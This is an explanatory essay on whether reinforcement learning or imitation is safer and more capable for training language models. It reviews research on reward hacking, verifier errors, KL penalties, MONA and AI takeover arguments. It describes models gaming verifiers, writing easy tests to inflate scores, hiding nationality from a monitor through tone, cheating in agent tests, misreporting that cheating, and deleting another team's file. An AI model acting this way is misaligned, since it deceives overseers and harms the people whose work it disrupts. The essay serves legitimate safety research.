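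The first part of the gain, finishing, comes from reaching an answer more often before running out of space. The second, reliability, comes from getting more of the finished attempts right. Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right, for an accuracy of 64.8%. Of the 22.8-point gain, finishing accounts for 0.30 × 0.72, or 21.6 points, and reliability accounts for 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2 points.

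To measure the third part, reach, Yang takes the RL model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Either model can miss a problem by bad luck, so Yang then subtracts the starting model's score on problems where the RL model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. The other two parts depended on whether the starting model could finish its answers within the length limit. The table shows the average changes on the main physics set, at the length limit each model's developers used in training.

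| Starting model | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Often ran out of space (4 models) | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Nearly always finished (16 models) | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes from shorter answers. Yang picked problems on which the RL models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models when limited to about 4,000 tokens (words and word fragments). At that limit, the RL models averaged 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%. With a limit 16 times as large, the starting models scored 80%.

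Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. With more attempts, the starting model solved most of them, and others depended on the form of the answer. The starting model got the physics wrong in every available attempt on only five. For a separate sample of problems where the RL model was merely more reliable, Yang used language models to look for the step that made the difference. They identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's other attempts.

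This definition of reach is strict because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved but didn't always finish, which account for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The starting models had already learned from stronger teachers, which may have left less for RL to add. Most models with at least 7 billion parameters showed slightly more reach than the smaller ones, although some of that came from the form of their answers.

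In a separate experiment, Yang tried to teach an eight-billion-parameter model new knowledge during a short RL run of up to 60 updates. The model got help such as hints about how to set up physics problems or a teacher's full solution. This help changed what the model did in training, but the model did no better on new problems than with RL alone. So an overseer who knows the answer can't assume that adding it to RL will teach the model the method, though Yang didn't test imitation on a large scale.

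### Four words in a hundred

If RL mostly brings out existing skills, a base model might need only a little help to match its RL version. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using a four-billion-parameter model and a version of it that they had trained with RL for 460 steps. They had the base model write the answer, but substituted the RL model's most likely next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions.

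| Method | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choices where they differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Letting the base model borrow tokens from the RL model recovered 90.5% of RL's gain. The RL model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered about a third of the gain. But inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule hurt performance, even though the RL model often wrote it before checking its work. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary words that suited the argument better than the base model's own.

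The base model wrote the other 96% of each answer, so it must already have had most of the necessary skills. But the 4% figure understates RL's influence, because each token from the RL model affects everything the base model writes after it. The mixed answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the mixture solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead is statistically clear over the RL model but not over the base model. This result suggests that RL's better choices don't have to come with a loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with an eight-billion-parameter model. On easier problems, borrowed tokens also recovered most of the gain for a three-billion-parameter model from another family.

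This is encouraging for an overseer who corrects the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger, because an answer of 6,200 tokens would need about 250 corrections rather than one per token. At 100 calls to the learner per correction, that is still 25,000 calls. The base model's uncertainty roughly indicates where corrections are needed, but the overseer still has to know which token to put there, and in this experiment that knowledge came from RL.

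### Training for longer

Most of these RL runs were short, so longer runs might find new solutions. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps and reported that it could solve a wider range of problems. A second version continued to 3,000 steps. According to Yang, it used 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions.

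ProRL also periodically reset the reference model, so that the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the learner instead of the original. This weakens the limit derived above. If the three-answer learner reaches its best probabilities at β = 0.25 and training restarts from there with the same penalty, each answer's multiplier is applied a second time. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.00, 0.17 and 0.83. With enough resets, the probability of C can come arbitrarily close to 1, provided the learner still produces C.

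Yang's measurements of the second version give only limited support to the claim that longer training widens a model's range. On physics, at the length limit used in training, its entire gain came from finishing its answers. It reliably solved at most three problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. But it produced two of the five physics successes that survived checking. When Yang recalculated reach for 16 of the 20 models, counting problems that the starting model left partly unfinished as unsolved, the second version's reach was 6.7 points and no other model's was above 2 points. Across the models whose developers reported the length of training, more training steps were only weakly associated with more reach.

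### New combinations of old skills

A model may also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using rules for transforming strings of letters. They first taught a model to apply individual rules, without any examples of one rule applied to the result of another. They then used RL to teach it to combine rules in this way, and the skill carried over to new combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses this result to argue that RL must do more than reweight answers the model already gives.

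A model that applies each of two rules correctly half the time might get the combination right a quarter of the time by chance, and RL could then reinforce those successes. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a stricter test. A model learned to make simple replacements in strings of symbols, and was then trained by RL with a score only for the final result. It learned to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Imitating the model's own correct attempts helped at first and then levelled off. This is close to the comparison that Li and Liu recommend, and RL did better. The setting is artificial, but the result suggests that an overseer who only gives the learner its own successes to imitate may not get everything that RL would.

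Other experiments suggest that RL helps a model combine skills only if the model has already seen some examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had already imitated solutions to two-problem chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

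In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), imitation followed by RL produced much higher accuracy than RL alone. On strings that needed four transformations in a row, RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy after training on 80 million tokens. Imitating worked examples of combined transformations brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together used half as many tokens as RL alone. When all the transformations kept the string the same length, imitation reached 48% and RL then raised accuracy to 61%.

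The results of RL also depend on the training tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills prepared models poorly for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on problems made by joining two existing ones. On three-part problems, the smallest model reached 69% accuracy and the largest 78%, compared with 40% and 58% after RL on the original problems.

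In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied how such combinations develop by training models on Countdown, the number puzzle, with RL alone. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and to use new arrangements of operations. They learned to split a puzzle into two equal halves before they learned to solve it as one long chain.

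Wholly new methods are harder to find. In OMEGA, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy usually stayed near zero after RL. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. Its success rate jumped after about 200 training steps, and it could then combine the kinds of motion it had practised. But it still almost never handled other kinds of motion, such as unusual repeating paths.

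Combining skills is one of the easiest things for an amplified overseer to demonstrate. It can have one copy of the learner apply g, have another apply f to the result, and write down both steps. Several of the 2018 algorithmic tasks worked this way, and the learner mastered them by imitation. Demonstration is harder when nobody knows which skills to combine, because the overseer then has to search for the right combination, as RL does.

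### Learning to turn back

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that RL can teach a model to recover from a wrong choice in a setting where imitating perfect solutions can't. The proof represents reasoning as a walk through a small network. The path from the start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, with L parallel routes through each link. Branches that don't contain the target are dead ends.

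The learner chooses its next move based only on its position and the direction it is facing. Before training, it picks among the available moves at random. The demonstrations show only shortest paths, so the demonstrator always takes the correct branch and never turns around.

After imitation, the learner always walks forward when facing forward. But it has never seen anyone walk back, so it still moves at random on the way out of a dead end. With five parallel routes per link, it gets back through one link without turning round with probability 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If it turns round, it walks all the way to the dead end again. Its chance of getting out without turning round is about 0.3% for a three-link branch and about one in seven trillion for a 15-link branch.

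The RL learner scores 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every move. Wandering in the wrong branch lowers its score, so it learns to keep walking back once it has turned around. Wei and Kim prove that the RL learner's expected search time grows in proportion to W × K, whereas the imitation learner's grows exponentially with K. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 links and five routes per link, the RL learner needed about 900 moves.

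The proof assumes the learner is a table of probabilities that doesn't remember where it has been or use the name of the target when choosing a move. It also assumes the learner knows the network perfectly before either kind of training starts. If a separate program stops the learner from repeating a move, most of the gap disappears, and the imitation learner needs only about L times as long as the RL learner.

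The demonstrations matter most. Wei and Kim also prove that a fresh learner that imitates the RL learner's walks, including the dead ends, becomes about as fast as the RL learner. The advantage therefore comes from seeing how to get out of a dead end. Polished solutions don't show this, but an overseer that searches with many helpers will hit dead ends of its own and can include some of them in its demonstrations, together with the way back.

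### Proofs that nobody could demonstrate

The largest models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so no one could have given the models a demonstration of the proof.

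The proofs show that AI systems can go beyond anything a person has demonstrated, but not how much of that ability came from RL. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) attributes the work to a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. Many agents, a proof checker and an expert's guidance would also help a model that had learned only by imitation. To isolate RL's share, a laboratory would have to test a version of the model from before its RL training with the same agent setup, guidance and number of attempts.

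An amplified overseer could work on such a problem similarly, by giving lemmas to copies of the learner, checking their results, and writing the finished proof for the learner to imitate.

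## Can the learner exploit the overseer's scores, and is imitation safer?

RL makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not they deserve their scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner earns a high score in a way the overseer did not intend. Dai saw this as a serious problem for RL in iterated amplification. If some bad answers fool the overseer, a long enough training run will sample one. The overseer will score it highly, and the update will make it more common, until the learner gives it regularly. An overseer who writes demonstrations only has to avoid writing such an answer, whereas one who scores attempts has to catch every one the learner produces.

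By 2018, researchers had used learned scores to train learners in video games and simulated robotics with little trouble of this kind. Dai suspected this was only because the runs used little computation, and that the problem would appear as RL scaled up.

### One bad answer in a million

Suppose one in a million of the learner's answers is an error that the overseer scores above everything else. If the learner draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps such an error with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

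| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

A search that is harmless at one scale therefore fails at another, although the overseer is equally reliable throughout.

Quantilisation, a method proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits the damage by drawing at random from the top 1% of the learner's answers, ranked by score, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining answer 100 times as likely as before, so an error that made up one in a million of the learner's answers appears at most once in 10,000 draws. This limit holds even if nobody knows which answers are errors.

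The same limit applies to good answers. If one answer in a thousand is excellent, quantilisation that samples from the top 1% gives an excellent answer at most 10% of the time. If errors make up 1% of the learner's answers, they could fill the entire top 1%, and the method would then give no protection.

### Does imitation avoid the search?

Christiano suggested two ways to keep RL from exploiting the overseer. A developer could keep the learner close to an imitator, with a KL penalty or something like quantilisation, or use the "meeting halfway" game, in which overseer and learner imitate each other. But he thought the overseer had to become robust anyway, because searching for the highest-scoring action works so well that a competitive system would need to do it in deployment as well as during training. Amplification also involves search, because it magnifies whatever searching the people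 inside it do.

The best-of-three recipe for codebreaking illustrates his point. After 19 rounds of perfect copying, the learner's answers are as good as the best of about a million random candidates. The learner would then give the one-in-a-million error 65% of the time, even though it never received a score.

Dai replied that the overseer's search is still likely to be safer, because the overseer knows about the specific problem. It can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating the kind that might trigger a flaw in its judgement. In the codebreaking example, eleven rounds were almost sure to find a working attack and had only a 0.4% chance of encountering the error, so a sensible overseer would stop there. RL's search does not take such facts into account, and its designers must choose safeguards in advance and apply them to every question.

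Saunders agreed with Dai about the danger but thought both forms of amplification share it. He hoped two methods might make the overseer robust. First, it could examine each new candidate more thoroughly than the last. If the chance that the nth candidate is an undetected error is one in a million divided by n², the chances for all candidates add up to less than 1.7 in a million, however long the search. If every candidate gets the same scrutiny, the total grows without limit. Increasing the scrutiny works only if enough of it would expose any error. Second, the overseer could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Saunders said that someone still had to show that either method works.

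Christiano mostly hoped for what he called security amplification, in which many copies working together are harder to fool than any one of them. He acknowledged that this would remove only weaknesses that come from the human, not those that training introduces. Dai added that splitting up a task is like programming, so the way it is split can also contain mistakes.

### Knowing what the learner knows

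An overseer can also fail by knowing less than the learner. Suppose the learner writes a story with a plot taken from an obscure novel. An overseer who has never read the novel will score the story as original, even if the overseer is cleverer than the learner. Christiano calls the problem of preventing this "informed oversight". The overseer needs to know whatever the learner knows that affects how good the answer is.

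An amplified overseer has an advantage here because its helpers are copies of the learner and know what it knows. It can ask a copy whether the plot comes from somewhere else. But this only works if the copy recognises the problem and reports it honestly. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked language models about their own attempts to cheat on tests, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged what they had done often described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

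An overseer that builds its own demonstration knows how it reached the answer. If it instead picks the best of several answers from copies of the learner, it faces the same problem as a judge in RL.

### When the verifier is wrong

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens when a verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts some wrong ones. The average score is a, the share of answers the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is a × (1 − h), where h is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a rises from 60% to 90% while h rises from 30% to 60%, the average score goes up by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 36%.

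Two effects can raise h. First, accepted errors contribute to the RL update in proportion to how common they already are, so they can reinforce themselves. Second, a change that teaches the model to favour correct answers over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more. In a simple simulation, training improved correctness when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

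They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had those two right and earlier ones wrong. The model first learned to imitate demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The hints and demonstrations encouraged this outcome, so the experiment shows how large the gap between the verifier's scores and correctness can be, but not how common such gaps are.

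A developer watching such a run would see only success. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. A verifier can give the same scores in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training then proceeds identically and leaves the same record. A penalty for moving away from the base model uses the same information, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

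The remedy is to check some of the accepted answers by a more reliable method. Moya and colleagues used these audits to make known errors less likely, and adjusted the update so that it didn't slow the rise in the overall acceptance rate. The probability the errors lost therefore went to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

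An amplified overseer could divide its effort in the same way. If a quick check takes five calls to the learner and a careful one takes another 100, auditing a quarter of the answers brings the average to 30 calls per answer. The audits help only if the careful check catches errors that the quick one misses.

### How often do current agents cheat?

Recent tests of AI agents show that cheating is common but varies widely between models. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal that the rules ban or that falls outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. The rates include 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

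The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and newer models' rates vary more widely on this test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

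These rates don't isolate the effect of RL, because the tests measure what finished models do and don't compare a model with a version trained only by imitation. AISI does attribute much of the behaviour to training methods, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). The spread in Gray Swan's results fits that explanation. If real tasks resembled the test scenarios, even the lowest rate would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs.

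### The limits of staying near an imitator

Christiano's first suggestion, holding the learner near an imitator, is close to what developers already do when they penalise a language model's KL divergence from its base model. However, this restricts rare errors much less than quantilisation, which limits how much more likely each answer can become, because KL divergence measures only the average departure from the original learner. Drawing from the top 1% of answers gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. An RL learner allowed the same divergence could give the one-in-a-million error 38% of the time, and would do so if no other answer scored anything. If allowed a divergence of 13.8, it could give the error every time.

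Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out another weakness. The developer wants the learner to stay close to a trusted person, but can only measure its distance from an imitation of that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule out that the person would. The imitator is still very close to the person by one measure, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is about 0.01. If the learner behaves exactly like the imitator, KL(learner ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(learner ‖ person) is infinite.

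More demonstrations don't necessarily solve this. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that weighs every program that could explain the person's behaviour, favouring shorter ones. For each program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever scores highest. Both fit all the demonstrations so far, so the data can't distinguish them.

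If the extra instructions take up 20 bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An RL learner can then switch to the high-scoring behaviour with a total KL divergence of at most about 13.9. The divergence depends on how simple the new event and the high-scoring behaviour are, not on how well the person behaved. With more experience, the simplest events that haven't happened yet become more complex, but extremely slowly. Developers of self-driving cars have faced a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up even with enormous data sets.

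Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. They trained another with RL to play a teacher, and rewarded it more when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation.

The teachers learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher with a limit of 20 used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence, and maintaining it then used little more. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to this teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to that of the teacher with a limit of 10 in 84.7%.

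A limit of 10 allows a learner to adopt behaviour that has about a one in 22,000 chance under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that RL can lead a learner to adopt simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out, but it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour tends to be simple.

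As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps several plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 40% and the second with probability 30%, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

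If the true explanation of the person's behaviour is among those it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A learner that stays within a KL limit of the imitator therefore stays within the same limit of the person. The imitator also needs less help over time. But no practical version exists yet, and a learner held this close to human behaviour may be unable to do some of what a more capable system could.

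### Rewarding steps by approval alone

A learner that takes several steps has another way to mislead the overseer: it can use an early step to make a later one easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove this incentive by changing what each step is trained for. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL trains step i to raise

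rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. Some versions give later rewards less weight. MONA trains step i to raise only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The learner can still follow long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

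For example, a model might write tests for a program and then write the program itself. The overseer scores the tests for correctness but doesn't notice whether they cover the whole task. The scores could look like this.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary RL favours easy tests because they earn a higher total score. MONA trains the test-writing step on the first score alone, so it favours thorough tests.

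Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scoring attempts the same way under ordinary RL and MONA. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write easy tests, and its programs scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA-trained model's programs scored lower in training but higher on the separate tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor missed. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without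 using nationality.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned, because the summary again earned a higher score for influencing a later result. Iterated amplification could have the same problem if a developer scored helpers' subanswers by how well the final answer did. Scoring each subanswer on its own merits would avoid it.

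MONA doesn't prevent the learner from fooling the overseer within a single step, so the overseer still has to understand each step. It may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would find AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, because experts at first thought that move was a mistake. But an overseer can approve a plan that it couldn't have devised or carried out, so the learner can still outperform a copy of the overseer. The experiments used only two-step tasks and a small grid world, so it's unclear how well the method works over hundreds of steps.

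### Is it safe to imitate people?

If the danger comes from searching for high scores, developers could train systems without scores. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and better training makes imitation more accurate.

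They reply to six arguments that such a system could still be dangerous, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and his co-authors. Not all of these writers think this is likely.

| How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses has a goal, and might seize resources to achieve it. | Its choices have only ever affected the calculation, so it has no reason to learn that they could affect the outside world. |
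| The imitator might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere generate its data, and copy harmful "mistakes" that they insert. | The data has simpler explanations that leave these beings out. |
| "Achieve X in the best possible way" is simpler to learn than "achieve X as a human would". | The imitator must fit all its data, and people don't take over the world to make sure of a task. |
| The imitator might continue a story in which an AI takes over. | A human author can't write a plan that would work in reality. |
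| Imitating human planning requires the ability to plan. | A part that works out a plan doesn't thereby carry it out. |
| A part with its own goal might imitate well during training and act on the goal later. | It has no reason to learn about life after training, and training would tend to replace a part that only ever approves the imitation. |

They are less sure of the last reply than of the others, because part of it depends on how the network is built.

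A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a strong objection to the main argument. No human has taken total control because no human could, the reader pointed out, which tells us little about what people would do with the ability. An imitator might therefore be safe because it lacks that ability rather than because of human motives. A defender of Cohen and Hutter replied that most people stop seeking power well before that point, and that a good imitator would too. The reader doubted this, and guessed that more than a tenth of people would take a tenth of the world's wealth without broad consent if they could.

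Another commenter objected that someone could train a model to imitate people who want mass death. The defender answered that such groups are unlikely to have the most powerful models. This answer depends on who trains the models, so it doesn't show that imitation is safe in itself.

### What a pure imitator gives up

Imitation's safety may come with a large loss of capability. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model trained to imitate people can copy what they know but not how they learn over months and years. He imagines a language model's network watching an RL program learn an Atari game over a million rounds of training. The network could learn to play as well as the program does at any stage. But to keep learning as the program does after its parameters are fixed, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network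 using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, although an ideal learner with unlimited computation could do it.

Byrnes gives a similar example comparing a language model with a human student. He predicts that a model that had never seen anything about linear algebra couldn't go on to make progress in the field if it were given textbooks on the subject but no further training. Each concept builds on others, and the model has to work them all out again in a limited number of steps every time it produces a word. A human student changes while reading, so the earlier chapters become familiar.

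One commenter replied that the model could write explanations and build on them, since each new word lets it carry a result from its last layer back to its first. RL could also train it to write notes that it can use easily. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. Nobody has run the experiment. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't settle the matter, because they build on a field people had already developed and don't come from models trained only by imitation.

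If Byrnes is right, a developer who wants open-ended learning has to add another learning method, and the safety argument for imitation no longer applies to the result. In his example, a Pac-Man program imitates players who are kind to the ghosts, but the kindness soon disappears if RL then trains the program on the game's score.

### Imitating an amplified overseer

Iterated amplification partly avoids Byrnes's objection, because its learner doesn't stay fixed. In each round, the overseer works something out with its helpers, and imitation training updates the learner's parameters to reproduce the result. Byrnes accepts that repeated self-training like this would count as real continual learning, but doubts it would lead language models to useful new concepts.

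But the learner is then imitating something that isn't a person, which weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument. The fact that no human has taken control of humanity offers little reassurance about an overseer built to do things that no human can. The claim about motives may still hold if everyone in the system means well, but nobody in it sees the whole answer. If an answer takes 10,000 calls to helpers, and each call has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful error that nobody notices, about 1% of answers contain such an error. The learner imitates these answers too, and then acts as the helpers in the next round.

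Two of the replies in the table are also weaker when the overseer is amplified, because it might plan much more thoroughly than a person and might be able to write a plan that works in reality. The other four concern how an imitator works internally and which explanations it prefers, so they apply about equally well whoever it copies.

So how safe imitation is depends on how the overseer finds its answers. If it searches a million candidates with a flawed test, a perfect copy of it has the same 63% error rate. If it builds its answers from steps it can check and understand, imitation doesn't reward the learner for finding flaws in the overseer's judgement. Even with a careful overseer, RL would reward the learner for this whenever an attempt that exploits a flaw scores higher than an honest one.
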